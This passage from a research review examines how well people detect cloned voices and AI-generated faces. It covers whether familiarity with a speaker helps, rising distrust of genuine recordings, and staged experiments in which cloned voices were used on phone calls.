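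Listeners did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech. In a follow-up with 25 new clips and 30 more listeners, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips, 77% for unscripted ones, and 83% for clips in which the speaker read out a question and then answered it. The unscripted clips still tended to be longer, so the experiment couldn't separate the effect of length from the effect of unscripted speech. Barrington and colleagues suggest that people keep a suspicious caller talking and ask open-ended questions. That may help on a live call, but not with a ten-second voice message like the one Denise's colleague received.

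Afterwards, listeners most often said they had listened for inflection, followed by breathing and background noise. Background noise didn't help them. The worst fifth of listeners mentioned breathing more often than the best fifth, who paid more attention to the pace of speech. Only six clips were classified correctly by everyone who heard them, and all six were genuine. They contained audible noise, mouth clicks and many "ums". People may take such sounds as a sign that a recording is real, but many genuine recordings don't have them.

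Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, removed those sounds from all their recordings. They took 40 speakers from a speech database, cloned each voice with a commercial tool and used one sentence from every voice. Fifty British listeners then judged whether each voice was human or AI-generated. They judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the genuine voices to be human. Average d′ was 0.10, not significantly different from zero.

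Another 50 listeners heard the same genuine voices mixed with artificial voices that weren't modelled on anybody. They called only 41% of these artificial voices human, and their average d′ was 1.3. So people could tell human voices from invented ones, but not from clones. In a third group, who heard all three kinds together, d′ for clones was 0.13, which was statistically distinguishable from zero but too small to be of much practical use.

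On average, the clones did not sound more human than real people, a possibility the researchers had considered because other experiments had found this effect with artificial faces. Some individual clones, however, got higher ratings for realness than the speakers they copied.

Barrington's listeners probably did better than Lavan's because they heard some unscripted speech and recordings with breaths and hesitations left in. In Barrington's follow-up, accuracy on scripted clips was 57%, which fits this explanation. The short message in Denise's voice would be closer to those scripted clips than to a conversation.

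### Suspicion of genuine speech

Lavan and colleagues also found that listeners who heard genuine voices among invented ones called 81% of the genuine voices human, while those who heard the same recordings among clones called only 62% of them human. The researchers suggest that convincing clones make listeners second-guess themselves and doubt real people too.

A larger study found a similar change over time. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, repeated an online game from 2021 in which players hear a clip, call it real or fake and immediately learn the answer. The first version had 472 players and fakes from 13 speech systems. The new one had 1,768 players and fakes from 138 systems. Its players made 35,532 judgements across genuine and fake clips. Accuracy on fakes hardly changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on genuine speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%.

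Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at hearing the traces of synthesis but have become more suspicious of all recordings. Suspicion can explain only part of the result, because suspicion alone would have led people to call more clips of every kind fake, and so to catch more fakes. The players in 2026 called more genuine clips fake but caught no more of the actual fakes. Their d′, which measures how well they told fake clips from genuine ones, works out at about 0.9, compared with 1.2 in 2021, while their response bias moved slightly towards "fake". Most likely, the newer fakes were harder to hear, and extra suspicion kept the players from catching fewer of them.

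The results for different systems support this. Players recognised 61% of fakes from commercial services, 66% of those from systems that generate speech the way a language model generates text, and about 75% of those from older designs. The commercial services are also the ones anybody can use, so the average of 71% is probably too optimistic for a message like Denise's.

It is less clear that people have come to distrust speech in daily life. Players chose to take part in a game about fakes, and anyone could join. Some of the genuine clips came from collections published after 2021, so the recordings may have been harder to judge. Better fakes could also have lowered trust within the game without any wider change in attitudes, if listeners doubt real voices more when they hear them among good clones, as in Lavan's experiments. With practice, players' accuracy rose slightly, from 67% in the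 first five rounds to 71% after more than 15, and levelled off at around round 20.

In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 Americans to act as moderators for an invented social media platform and mark any stretch of speech that sounded artificial. Listeners marked only 8.3% of the speech in fully synthetic clips, compared with 3.6% in fully genuine ones. Warning them about a malicious group or labelling a clip as coming from a verified source made no reliable difference on average. Listeners did rate the synthetic clips as more mechanical, so they seem to have heard a difference without acting on it.

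The two tasks ask for different things. A player in the game has to say "real" or "fake" every time, and "fake" costs nothing. A moderator has to point to the part that sounds wrong, and doing nothing counts as "real". Someone scrolling through a town page is probably more like the moderator, who lets most things pass. Somebody who has to rule on a disputed recording is more like the player. (Erscoi and Kinnunen used only 20 clips, five of them fully synthetic, so their percentages could easily differ with other material.)

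### When a genuine recording needs to be believed

That second situation matters to private people too. Suppose Denise's employer leaves her a threatening voicemail. She plays it to a tribunal of three people who have never heard him speak, and he falsely claims it's a clone. In the 2026 game, players called genuine speech fake 36% of the time. If the three members judged the voicemail independently at that rate, there would be a 74% chance that at least one thought it was fake, or 62% at the 2021 rate. A real tribunal would have other evidence and time to discuss it, but the employer only needs to create some doubt.

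Denise could offer another recording of him for comparison, but strangers may not recognize that the voice is the same. When Tang and Groh's listeners compared two genuine recordings of one speaker, they thought they were hearing different people 31% of the time. A politician who has to show that a recording is genuine can often point to journalists who were there or to other footage of the same event. Denise was alone when she played the voicemail, and the best evidence may be in the phone company's records.

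Strangers may also suspect that a real person's message is fake. If a woman loses her phone abroad and leaves a message for an insurance clerk from a borrowed one, the clerk may suspect a clone and refuse to help. People who know her could vouch for her, but someone who doesn't know her may have to make the decision.

Müller and Choong warn that doubt about genuine recordings could weaken them as evidence in journalism, court cases and private life, even if no one has made a fake. They recommend that public campaigns warn against too much suspicion as well as too little. Their game measured only how players labelled short clips, so it can't show how often a court or an employer rejects a genuine recording.

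### Good recognisers and fake faces

Müller and Choong cite a pooled analysis of 56 studies in which people detected fakes most accurately in audio, averaging 62%, compared with 55.5% across all media. People differ greatly in how well they recognise faces, so police forces might hope that their best recognisers would also be good at spotting fakes.

*Deepfake Detection in Super-Recognizers and Police Officers* (Ramon, Vowels and Groh, 2024) tested how well people detect deepfakes in two tasks. In one, 193 people saw pairs of videos and chose the one with the manipulated face. In the other, 132 people watched single videos and rated how confident they were that each was fake. About half the participants in each task were super-recognisers, who did not do significantly better than the others in either task. They did slightly better with single videos, but the difference didn't meet the significance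 threshold, which the researchers had made strict because they were making so many comparisons.

The researchers also studied Berlin police officers who had already taken a demanding five-part face recognition test based on real police images. Officers' ranks on this test had almost no relation to how well they detected fakes. The correlations were 0.12 for the pairs and −0.03 for the single videos, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

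Recognising people and spotting fakes therefore seem to be largely separate skills, at least for these videos. But the fakes came from a detection contest some years earlier, and Ramon and colleagues say newer fakes might give different results. They also suggest that movement in the videos may have helped everyone, since super-recognisers have shown their advantage mainly with still pictures.

With still pictures, super-recognisers have a small advantage. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, they identified 41% of synthetic faces, compared with 30% to 31% for two groups of ordinary viewers, but still took most of the synthetic faces for real. Dolan (2026), in *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*, describes another study in which super-recognisers had a slight advantage. Its explanation is that computer-generated faces tend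 to be unusually close to the average face, and that people who are very good with faces pick up on this without being aware of it.

But these pictures showed people who don't exist, so they were not clones. Scientific American explains that image generators compose such faces from patterns shared by the many faces in their training data, so the results tend to look fairly typical. A face swap or a generated picture of Denise has to keep what is distinctive about her to look like her. It may therefore lack the averageness that super-recognisers notice, which could be one reason they did no better with the Berlin videos.

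### What training can add

Most early training taught people to look for visible mistakes, such as badly drawn hair or a tooth in the middle of the mouth, with mixed results. The super-recogniser study cites one experiment in which such training and feedback improved accuracy by about 10%, and another in which three kinds of training made no significant difference. Its own training took about five minutes and helped ordinary viewers and super-recognisers about equally. The researchers think super-recognisers use other cues, because they should have gained less from the training if their advantage came from spotting these mistakes.

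In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) taught people to attend to the general impression a face makes. According to the Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), the training drew attention to six qualities: distinctiveness, memorability, proportion, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. Artificial faces tend to be more symmetrical, well-proportioned and attractive than real ones, and untrained viewers often take these traits as signs that a face is human. The training got people to notice the six qualities but didn't tell them how to use them.

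After training, all 45 participants did better on faces they hadn't seen before, and their average accuracy nearly doubled. Accuracy can double only if it starts at 50% or less, so part of the gain may have come from reversing a mistaken rule. The best participants became almost perfect, and participants' confidence began to match their accuracy. People who took the test twice without training did not improve in the same way, so practice can't explain the gains. A team in Canada got similar results with an online version.

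All the artificial faces in this training came from one family of image generators, StyleGAN, and the researchers don't yet know whether the training works on faces from other generators. They also want to confirm that the effect lasts. The University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) describes another short course that still helped people 20 days later.

Neither result shows that training would help a stranger recognise a clone of Denise. The qualities that Dawel and colleagues taught are typical of invented faces, but a good clone would have Denise's own symmetry and proportions. The evidence on training people to detect imitations of real people is older and mixed. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) reviewed 40 studies from before 2024 that used likenesses of existing people, and excluded invented faces. More than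 half of the publications used fakes of ordinary people, so the participants were usually strangers to the person shown. Some kinds of training and advice helped and others did not, and none of the experiments retested people later to see whether any improvement lasted.

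## Whether knowing the person helps in spotting a clone

Most researchers who have tested whether familiarity helps with clones have used famous people in place of wives and colleagues. Their results conflict.

### Famous voices

Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues (2021), in *Hello, It's Me*, found the clearest advantage for well-known voices. They played pairs of clips to 200 Americans and asked whether the same person was speaking in both, with "yes", "no" and "not sure" as the possible answers. Some speakers were strangers, and two were Donald Trump and Michelle Obama, whose voices more than 90% of the listeners had heard before. When one clip was genuine and the other was a clone, listeners answered "no" 80% of the time for the famous speakers but only 50% for the strangers.

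A short introduction to a voice made no difference. Listeners heard between 30 seconds and two minutes of four further speakers before judging them, and still rejected only 50% of the clones. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) also introduced the voices, playing 30 people about 15 seconds of each of four newsreaders. These listeners then correctly labelled 67% of clips as real or fake, and some said they had judged a clip by whether it sounded like the voice they remembered. But everyone heard the introductions, so the study can't show whether they helped.

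The difference between 80% and 50% in Wenger's survey is less impressive when compared with the answers for genuine pairs. Listeners never answered "no" to two genuine clips of the same stranger, but they did so for 7% of the genuine pairs from Trump and Obama. If any answer other than "yes" counts as doubt, listeners doubted 96% of the famous clones and 24% of the famous genuine pairs, compared with 83% and 9% for strangers. Sensitivity (d′) is then nearly the same, at about 2.5 for the famous voices and 2.3 for the strangers. Listeners were more doubtful about the famous voices, whether cloned or genuine, possibly because the genuine recordings of them varied more.

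Wenger's question was also about identity, so a "no" doesn't show that the listener heard anything synthetic. The clones were poor by today's standards, so we shouldn't expect people to reject 80% of clones of a famous voice now. Listeners gave a firm "yes" to only 17% of the clones of strangers' voices, whereas the median listener in the experiment by Barrington and colleagues accepted 83%.

López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, tested more directly whether knowing a voice helps listeners spot a clone. They cloned voices with a commercial product and had 28 native Spanish speakers label 80 clips, half of them clones, as natural or artificial. After each celebrity interview, listeners also said whether they knew the voice. For the Spanish interviews, they were right 76.7% of the time when they knew the speaker and 73.9% when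 they didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Only 20 of the clips came from Spanish interviews, so the experiment could easily have missed an advantage of a few percentage points. The published averages also combine genuine and cloned clips, which hides any tendency to trust a familiar voice. Knowing the language seems to have mattered more than knowing the speaker. Listeners correctly identified 71% of the clones in the Spanish interviews as clones but only 49% in the Japanese ones, and hardly any of them spoke Japanese. However, the software may also have cloned one language better than the other. A stranger in Denise's town shares her husband's general knowledge of how people talk.

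Hope McVean's preliminary results, described in her article for CREST, suggest the opposite. Her 120 participants correctly identified about 73% of AI-generated clips of Linus Sebastian, who presents technology videos on YouTube and has a smaller following than Donald Trump. They identified only 63% of the AI-generated clips of Trump.

Familiarity appeared to help listeners spot clones in Wenger's survey, where Trump was one of the two familiar speakers, but appeared to hurt in McVean's, where he was the more familiar of two speakers. With so few voices, either result could be due to the particular clones used. The software may have copied Trump better than Sebastian, or Trump's way of speaking may be easier to copy. McVean's article also gives no figures for genuine clips, so it doesn't show whether listeners were worse at telling real from fake or just more inclined to believe they were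 hearing Trump.

### Photographs of celebrities

In the second experiment of *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (2025), Robin Kramer and his co-authors avoided the problem of having only a few famous people by using 100 celebrities, mostly Hollywood actors. They gave ChatGPT a real photograph of each celebrity and had it generate a new picture of the same person in a different pose. Each of 115 viewers then saw 100 pictures, half of them synthetic, with the celebrity's name above the picture. For each picture, viewers said whether it was a real photo or computer-generated, then rated how familiar they had been with that person's face, from 1 to 7.

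The name was on the screen, so viewers didn't have to work out who was in the picture. Their overall accuracy was 52%, about the same as guessing. Familiarity made viewers more likely to recognise a real photograph as real, with estimated accuracy rising from 59% for the least familiar faces to 79% for the most familiar. For synthetic pictures, accuracy fell slightly, from 34% to 29%.

In the third experiment, the researchers placed a genuine photograph of the same celebrity on each side of the picture and labelled both as real. Another 127 people judged the middle picture. The table gives the estimates for the lowest and highest familiarity ratings in both experiments, with d′ calculated from the percentages.

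| What viewers saw | Familiarity with the face | Real photos judged real | Synthetic pictures judged synthetic | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One picture | Lowest | 59% | 34% | −0.2 |
| One picture | Highest | 79% | 29% | 0.3 |
| Picture with two labelled real photos | Lowest | 55% | 55% | 0.3 |
| Picture with two labelled real photos | Highest | 69% | 57% | 0.7 |

In both experiments, people who knew a face were slightly better at telling real pictures from synthetic ones, but almost all of the improvement was in recognising the real ones. When viewers saw only one picture, they also became more inclined to answer "real" as familiarity increased, and this outweighed the small gain in sensitivity. The column for synthetic pictures shows no useful effect of familiarity, so friends may be no better than strangers at catching a fake picture of Denise. Friends might be more help when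 a genuine picture of her needs to be believed.

The researchers found the real photographs through Google, so the fans may have done better with them because they had seen some before, rather than because they knew the face. Denise's friends would have that advantage only with pictures she had already shared.

The reference photographs made more difference than familiarity. Averaged over all levels of familiarity, they raised the detection of synthetic pictures from 32% to 56%, but accuracy on real photographs fell from 70% to 62%. Viewers became better at telling the two apart (d′ rose from 0.10 to 0.46) and also much readier to answer "computer-generated". If their response bias had stayed the same, better sensitivity would have raised detection to only about 40%, so it accounts for roughly a third of the improvement and the change in bias accounts for the rest.

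This help depended on the labels. In a fourth experiment, 120 people saw three pictures of a celebrity, without being told which they could trust, and had to decide which one, if any, was synthetic. When one was synthetic, the estimated chance of picking it out was 26%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four possible answers. Familiarity raised the chance from 22% to 31%. A friend with an old album of photographs of Denise is like the viewers who had labels, while someone who searches for her name after a fake has spread may be more like the viewers who didn't.

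Kramer and colleagues note that familiarity helped more in earlier research on deepfake videos than in their own study. They suggest that videos give viewers more clues, such as the quality of the sound and how well it matches the lips. They also suspect that the image generator was trained on more pictures of the most famous celebrities, which would make its fakes of them the most convincing. If so, viewers saw the best fakes of the faces they knew best, which could have hidden a real benefit of familiarity. That problem wouldn't arise with Denise, because hardly any image generator will have learned her face in advance.

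### A professor, friends and lecturers

The most useful evidence comes from people who know the speaker in ordinary life. *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes* (Barnekow, Binder and colleagues, 2021) comes close to providing such evidence. The researchers cloned the voice of a professor at their university and asked 102 people to judge 21 clips, ten genuine and eleven cloned. Some of the cloned clips contained statements the professor had never made, including an instruction to enter a top grade. Participants could answer "real", "rather real", "rather fake", "fake" or "no idea".

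| Listeners | Number | Clones detected | All clips judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who knew the professor in person | 14 | 63% | 67% |
| Students who knew the professor only from online lectures | 19 | 55% | 57% |
| Colleagues and other faculty members | 17 | 27% | 38% |
| Mixed group, about two-thirds of whom didn't know the voice | 52 | 27% | 33% |

On average, the 102 participants detected 37% of the clones. In their review of earlier experiments, Gohsen and colleagues mistakenly report this as the result for people who were familiar with the professor. The largest group consisted mainly of people who had never heard the professor, while the students who had met the professor detected 63% of the clones.

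Those students also did better on genuine clips, scoring about 71%, compared with about 50% for the colleagues and 40% for the mixed group (calculated from the two columns of percentages). So they weren't just calling everything fake. This is the best evidence that personal familiarity can help people recognise a clone.

The professor's colleagues had presumably known the professor for longer than most students had, but they detected no more clones than the mixed group. Barnekow et al. think the students may have had better hearing, more experience with information technology and more motivation to do well. They also suspect that some participants ignored the instruction to listen only once. The colleagues were aged 29 to 64 and the students 18 to 31, so hearing could explain part of the gap. However, Müller and Choong found little association between age and detection in their much larger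 online game.

Another possible reason is that the students had heard the professor lecture. The researchers made the clone from recordings of lectures, so it probably sounded like the professor lecturing, while colleagues may have known the voice mainly from meetings and conversations. The data don't show whether this explanation is right. The percentages are also hard to compare with guessing, because the researchers left out the "no idea" answers and gave "rather real" and "rather fake" half the weight of a definite answer. The clone needed about three hours of recordings, and its quality reflects the technology of 2021.

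More recent research with friends has instead measured listeners' impressions of voices. Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025), in *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of friends. Forty-seven of these people listened to genuine and cloned clips of themselves and their friend, and rated how trustworthy, attractive, competent and dominant each voice sounded. Another 47 people, who knew neither speaker, rated the same voices.

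People who knew the speaker rated the clones the same as or lower than the recordings for trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence, while strangers tended to rate the clones higher. Clones that seemed closer to the original speaker received better ratings. The researchers suggest that cloning software smooths out accents and ways of speaking, bringing them nearer to what most people prefer. A clone might therefore sound pleasant to a stranger but seem to a friend to be missing something of the speaker.

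Friends evidently react to differences that strangers don't mind. But a friend can rate a clone as less trustworthy without identifying it as artificial. Denise's husband might think she sounds a little cold in the message and still be certain she sent it. A test of detection would need to ask the pairs which clips were real.

Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026) also collected ratings in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*. They gave an animated character a real person's cloned voice and asked whether people who knew that person would attribute the same personality to the character. In the first experiment, 17 students heard the character speak in their lecturer's cloned voice. In the second, 65 followers of two social media personalities heard the cloned voice of the one they knew better. Everyone also rated the same character with a clone of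 an unfamiliar voice.

When the character had the lecturer's voice, the students' ratings of its likability and agreeableness were closer to their ratings of the lecturer. The followers showed no such effect, although their ratings of how outgoing the character seemed moved slightly towards their ratings of the person they knew. The familiar voice did not significantly change their ratings of trust.

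The followers' comments are more informative about clones than the ratings are. In comments on the familiar voice, followers mentioned recognising it 17 times, and they often said that it resembled the speaker while pointing out where it differed. One comment described the familiar voice as comparatively natural or pleasant, compared with five for the unfamiliar voice. These listeners could see an animated character with a stiff face, so they had no reason to think the real person was talking. That makes the differences easier to notice than they would be in a seemingly ordinary message. Kuch and colleagues warn that family members, close friends and long-term colleagues may respond differently.

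To test directly whether familiarity helps, researchers would ask relatives and friends to label genuine and cloned clips of someone they know well, and ask strangers to label the same clips. López-Jareño and colleagues recommend studying clones of friends and acquaintances, and McVean plans to study clones of family and friends. Until such results are available, the evidence depends too heavily on Barnekow's sample of 14 students.

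### Why the results conflict

Knowing a voice could make people more sensitive to small errors in a clone of it. A husband who has heard thousands of hours of his wife's speech might notice that a vowel is slightly wrong or that a pause comes too early. Lavan and colleagues suggest that their clones might be less convincing to people who know the speakers well, but they tested only listeners who didn't know the speakers. Kanber and colleagues found that the brain stores familiar voices in more detail, which fits this suggestion.

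The same detail could also make people more tolerant of an odd recording. Kramer and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation of their results, since a fake may pass if it stays within the range of appearances a viewer has come to accept. They also cite research in which people who knew a face were no better, and possibly worse, at noticing subtle changes to it.

These two explanations predict different patterns. Greater sensitivity should improve people's judgements of both genuine and synthetic material, whereas greater tolerance should make them accept more of both, which improves their judgements of genuine material but worsens their judgements of fakes. Kramer's second experiment mostly showed greater tolerance, with a small gain in sensitivity. In Barnekow's study, the students who knew the professor in person showed the pattern expected from greater sensitivity. Both effects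 are probably real, and people who know someone well may be both more sensitive and more tolerant.

People accept only limited changes to a familiar voice, as the couples who rejected heavily altered recordings of their partners showed. In *VoiceMorph*, Shimizu, Gao and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit with people's own voices. They gradually blended the voice of each of 21 participants with that of somebody similar. On average, participants stopped recognising themselves when the other voice made up about 35% of the blend, though older participants accepted more of it. One's own voice is an unusual case because people normally hear it partly through the bones of the skull. A clone also need not contain any of another person's voice, so a good one could stay well within the limit.

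Listeners' beliefs about the person can also affect their answers. One of McVean's participants called the speaker an "idiot" and concluded from this that he must be the real Trump. McVean suggests that a familiar voice, unlike a stranger's, brings to mind everything a listener knows and feels about the speaker, and that this can distract the listener from the sound.

Beliefs like these could help or hurt, depending on what the clone says. Denise's husband may find it unthinkable that she would steal the trip money, and so doubt even a perfect clone. If the clip asked him to pick up some milk, his knowledge of her would give him no reason for doubt. A competent fraudster will choose something believable. An experiment therefore needs to use the same words in the genuine and cloned clips, as López-Jareño and colleagues did. Otherwise, researchers might mistake a husband's knowledge of his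 wife's character for an ability to hear that her voice is cloned.

The quality of the clones may explain more of the conflict than any other factor. The two voice experiments in which familiarity seemed to help date from 2021, when clones were much easier to detect. López-Jareño's clones and Kramer's pictures came from commercial products several years newer. Familiarity made no significant difference with López-Jareño's clones, and it clearly helped viewers pick out synthetic pictures only in Kramer's fourth experiment, where the gain was modest. People who know a speaker have learned the range of that speaker's voice, and a crude clone may fall outside that range while a better one falls within it. If so, familiarity helps with crude clones but gradually stops helping as clones improve.

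Wenger and colleagues describe an experiment from about six years before their own, with an even more primitive speech synthesiser, in which listeners were right about half the time whether or not they knew the voice. If bad clones always favoured people who know the speaker, listeners who knew the voice should have done much better than those who didn't. Wenger's team thought the public might have become more aware of synthetic speech in the meantime. That would make listeners more suspicious, which fits the many doubts that listeners in the later experiment expressed about genuine recordings of Trump and Obama.

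Differences between clones can also be larger than any likely effect of familiarity. In Müller and Choong's game, detection rates for older speech systems and commercial services differed by about 14 percentage points. In López-Jareño's experiment, the difference between known and unknown speakers was less than three points. Researchers who compare one famous person with one unknown person can therefore mistake a difference in clone quality for an effect of familiarity. To separate the two, they would need to play clones of varying quality to people who know the speaker and people who don't, which none of these experiments did.

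A clone of Denise's voice might or might not be good enough to fool her husband. Ten seconds of her speaking calmly gives the software little information about how she laughs or tells someone off, and her husband knows both. But whoever makes the clip chooses what it contains, and a short, calm message avoids most of what only her husband could judge.

### How many people know the voice

Even a small chance of noticing could matter if enough people who know the voice hear the clip. Suppose that each of them has a 5% chance of noticing that it is a clone. The number is invented, and is lower than most of the experimental results because people in daily life aren't usually looking for fakes. The chance that one such person misses the clone is 95%. If they all judge independently, the chance that at least one of n people notices is

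1 − 0.95ⁿ.

If each listener independently has a 5% chance of noticing a clone, the chance that at least one notices is 14% with three listeners and 99% with 100. This difference in audience size could explain why a clone of a film star is found out when a clone of a private individual isn't, even if the individual's friends know their voice as well as fans know the star's.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. All 100 people hear the same clip, and a clip that deceives one of them will probably deceive many others. Suppose that half of all clones are so good that nobody notices them, while each listener has a 10% chance of noticing any of the rest. The average chance is still 5% per listener, but the chance that at least one of 100 listeners notices is now only about 50%, because adding listeners doesn't help with the clones that nobody can notice. People who discuss the clip before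 deciding are not independent either, since a confident friend can persuade the others that it is genuine.

Some listeners will also doubt genuine recordings. If each of 100 people who know Denise has a 2% chance of calling a genuine clip of her a clone, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them will do so. The table compares these cases and adds one in which only a fifth of those who notice the clone say so publicly. Every row except the second assumes that listeners judge independently.

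| Invented case | 3 people who know her | 20 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one notices a clone (5% chance each) | 14% | 64% | 99% |
| The same, if half of all clones deceive everyone | 14% | 44% | 50% |
| At least one notices and says so publicly | 3% | 18% | 63% |
| At least one wrongly doubts a genuine clip (2% chance each) | 6% | 33% | 87% |

A single doubter in a large group is therefore poor evidence of a clone. At the rates in the first and last rows, exactly one doubter among 100 people is much more likely for a genuine clip (27%) than for a clone (3%), because a clone would usually produce several. A celebrity can have enough fans for the number of doubters to help distinguish a clone from a genuine recording, but three friends are too few.

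The calculation also supports the familiarity explanation only if people who know Denise notice more often than strangers do. Suppose that each stranger who hears the clip on the town page has a 0.1% chance of realising unprompted that it is a clone. If 3,000 strangers hear it, there is a 95% chance that at least one notices, which is much higher than the chance that at least one of her three friends does. A large audience can make up for a very low individual chance of noticing, so on these numbers it would hardly matter how few people know her.

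But friends are better placed than strangers to check a clip and to be believed if they say it is fake. If a stranger comments under the post that the voice sounds fake, other readers have little reason to believe it, and they will have seen people say the same about genuine recordings. Denise's colleague can say they have worked together for years, and can ring Denise to ask, even if the clip sounded perfect. If anyone plays Denise the clip, she will know she never said those words.

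Even then, the people who heard the clip may never hear the correction. The colleague may keep her doubts to herself, or tell only Denise's husband. She may post a reply after most readers have moved on, and some who see it may think she is covering for a friend. If the clip was a private message asking for money, the recipient may be the only person who heard it, and may already have sent the money.

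## Staged calls in which a cloned voice deceives the listener

The listeners in these experiments knew they were taking a test, and many knew that some of the voices were artificial. When Denise's husband answers the phone and hears her voice, he thinks about what she wants. A few researchers have staged calls to see how people respond to a cloned voice when they have no reason to expect one.

### An interviewer with a cold

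Fourteen computer science students from Wenger and colleagues' own department took part in a ten-minute Zoom interview about voice assistants and privacy. Everyone kept their cameras off, supposedly to protect the students' privacy. One of the two interviewers spoke normally, while the other played clips of their own cloned voice from a tablet next to the microphone. The cloned voice asked how often the student used voice assistants, then asked the student to open a website and type in their student number. The team made the clone with the same software as the crude clones in its survey.

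All 14 students answered the question, opened the website and gave their number without showing any hesitation. When the researchers revealed the trick, four were astonished. One was glad nobody had asked for a bank account number, because they would have given it.

The researchers knew the clone sounded poor, so they prepared an excuse, telling ten of the students that the second interviewer was unwell and would speak only now and then. Seven students later said this had settled any doubts about the voice. Four students said something had seemed off, and Wenger and colleagues report that these were the four who hadn't heard the excuse. If the excuse had no effect, the chance of this exact match would be one in 1,001. The count of four may be slightly wrong, since the paper quotes remarks about an odd voice from six students, but the chance that six doubters would include all four who hadn't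 heard the excuse would still be only about 1.5%.

The excuse affected what the students thought but did not change their behavior, because those who had doubts complied too. One of them thought the voice was "very obviously" fake but kept quiet because they had taken part in other studies that involved deception.

Seven students didn't know the second interviewer's voice at all. Two knew it slightly, three moderately, one very well and one extremely well. One student told the interviewers that the voice had seemed "pretty weird", but that they had gone along with it because they trusted both of them.

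Since nobody refused, the experiment can't show whether familiarity made any difference. The sample is also small. Although all 14 people complied, the true compliance rate could be as low as 77% (95% confidence interval). For the five who knew the voice at least moderately well, it could be as low as 48%. Twelve of the 14 were men, and all were between 20 and 35. The researchers had expected computer science students to be among the hardest people to fool.

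The experiment also had no comparison group who heard the second interviewer's natural voice. Students may give their number to researchers from their own department regardless of the voice they hear, and the ethics board didn't allow the team to ask for anything more personal. Although the voice was synthetic, the second interviewer was on the call and did want the number.

### A relative's voice from a relative's number

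*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) comes closer to the husband's situation. Its 14 participants were seven pairs of relatives or friends. It seems that one person in each pair lent their voice for cloning and the other received the scam call, which appeared to come from a number they trusted. The researchers looked for common themes in the participants' accounts and describe the familiar voice and trusted number as highly persuasive in getting people to do what the caller asked. Both those who took the calls and those who lent their voices thought the scam would work particularly well in a family emergency, such as a child held for ransom, a grandchild under arrest or a relative in a car accident.

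Unlike Wenger's interviews, these calls combined personal familiarity with a false request, so they are more direct evidence that knowing a voice well doesn't reliably protect someone who isn't expecting a clone. But if only one person in each pair took a call, there were just seven listeners. Even if all seven had complied, the true compliance rate could be as low as 59%.

The calls also used the cloned voice and the trusted number together, so we can't tell which of them persuaded the listener. If Denise's name appears on her husband's phone, he has decided who is calling before he hears a word. To separate the two effects, researchers could call some people from an unknown number using the clone, and others from the trusted number using a stranger's voice.

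*Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (Tu, Doupé and colleagues, 2019) describes an older experiment that gives some idea of what a perfect clone could achieve. Female colleagues phoned 50 employees and tried to get their online banking usernames and passwords. The employees knew the callers, and the voices were real, but only 32% gave the details. People will do some things for a voice they know and refuse others, so the 14 student numbers given in Wenger's interviews are weak evidence of how many people would send money.

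### Voice, number, story and urgency

Tu and colleagues' experiment didn't clone any real person's voice, but it was large enough to compare different parts of a scam. In March 2017, they sent ten versions of a recorded message to 3,000 work phones at Arizona State University, with each version going to 300 phones. Anyone who pressed 1 then heard a request for the last four digits of their Social Security number, which Americans often use to prove their identity. The system recorded only whether the person pressed any digits, and 148 people did. The researchers subtracted those who later said they hadn't believed the call, which left 111 people, or 3.7%, who may have been deceived.

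Most calls reached an answering machine, so the rate among people who heard the message was higher. Of the 256 people who pressed 1, 58% then entered digits.

| Comparison | Possibly deceived |
|---|---|
| Story about university pay, or about a tax lawsuit (both from a local number) | 21 of 300, or 6 of 300 |
| Toll-free number, or Washington number | 12 of 300, or 2 of 300 |
| Office name on the screen, or no name | 31 of 300, or 21 of 300 |
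| Human voice, or synthetic voice | 6 of 300, or 2 of 300 |
| Female synthetic voice, or male synthetic voice | 10 of 300, or 2 of 300 |
| Threat, or reward | 23 of 600, or 19 of 600 |

The supposed caller and the story had the clearest effect. In the researchers' own test, calls about university pay or a bonus possibly deceived 39 of 600 people, while calls from the supposed tax office deceived three of 600. The tax calls came from a Washington number and the university calls from a local one, which could have affected the result. But in the first row of the table, which compares only calls from local numbers, the university story still deceived more than three times as many people. When asked why they hadn't believed the tax calls, most people said that the tax office doesn't make calls like that or that they had already heard about the scam.

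The paper's abstract presents a faked caller ID as the key factor, but the evidence for this is weaker than the abstract suggests. Showing an office name made no statistically significant difference, and the result is compatible with anything from a small drop in the number of people deceived to a doubling. The toll-free number did make a significant difference. The name on the screen belonged to an invented office, "W-2 Administration", so the experiment can't show what effect a wife's name would have. Three people also misread the display. They said they had believed the call partly because it came from a university number, but none of the calls did.

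The other differences were not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. So few people fell for the tax calls that only a large effect of the voice would have been detectable.

*AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* also separates the effect of the story from that of the voice. Each of 4,100 American adults heard a recording or read a transcript of one call and was asked whether they would do what the caller wanted. When the same five AI voices delivered different stories, the odds of answering "yes" or "unsure" were about three times higher for an appeal for donations than for a message about a bank card.

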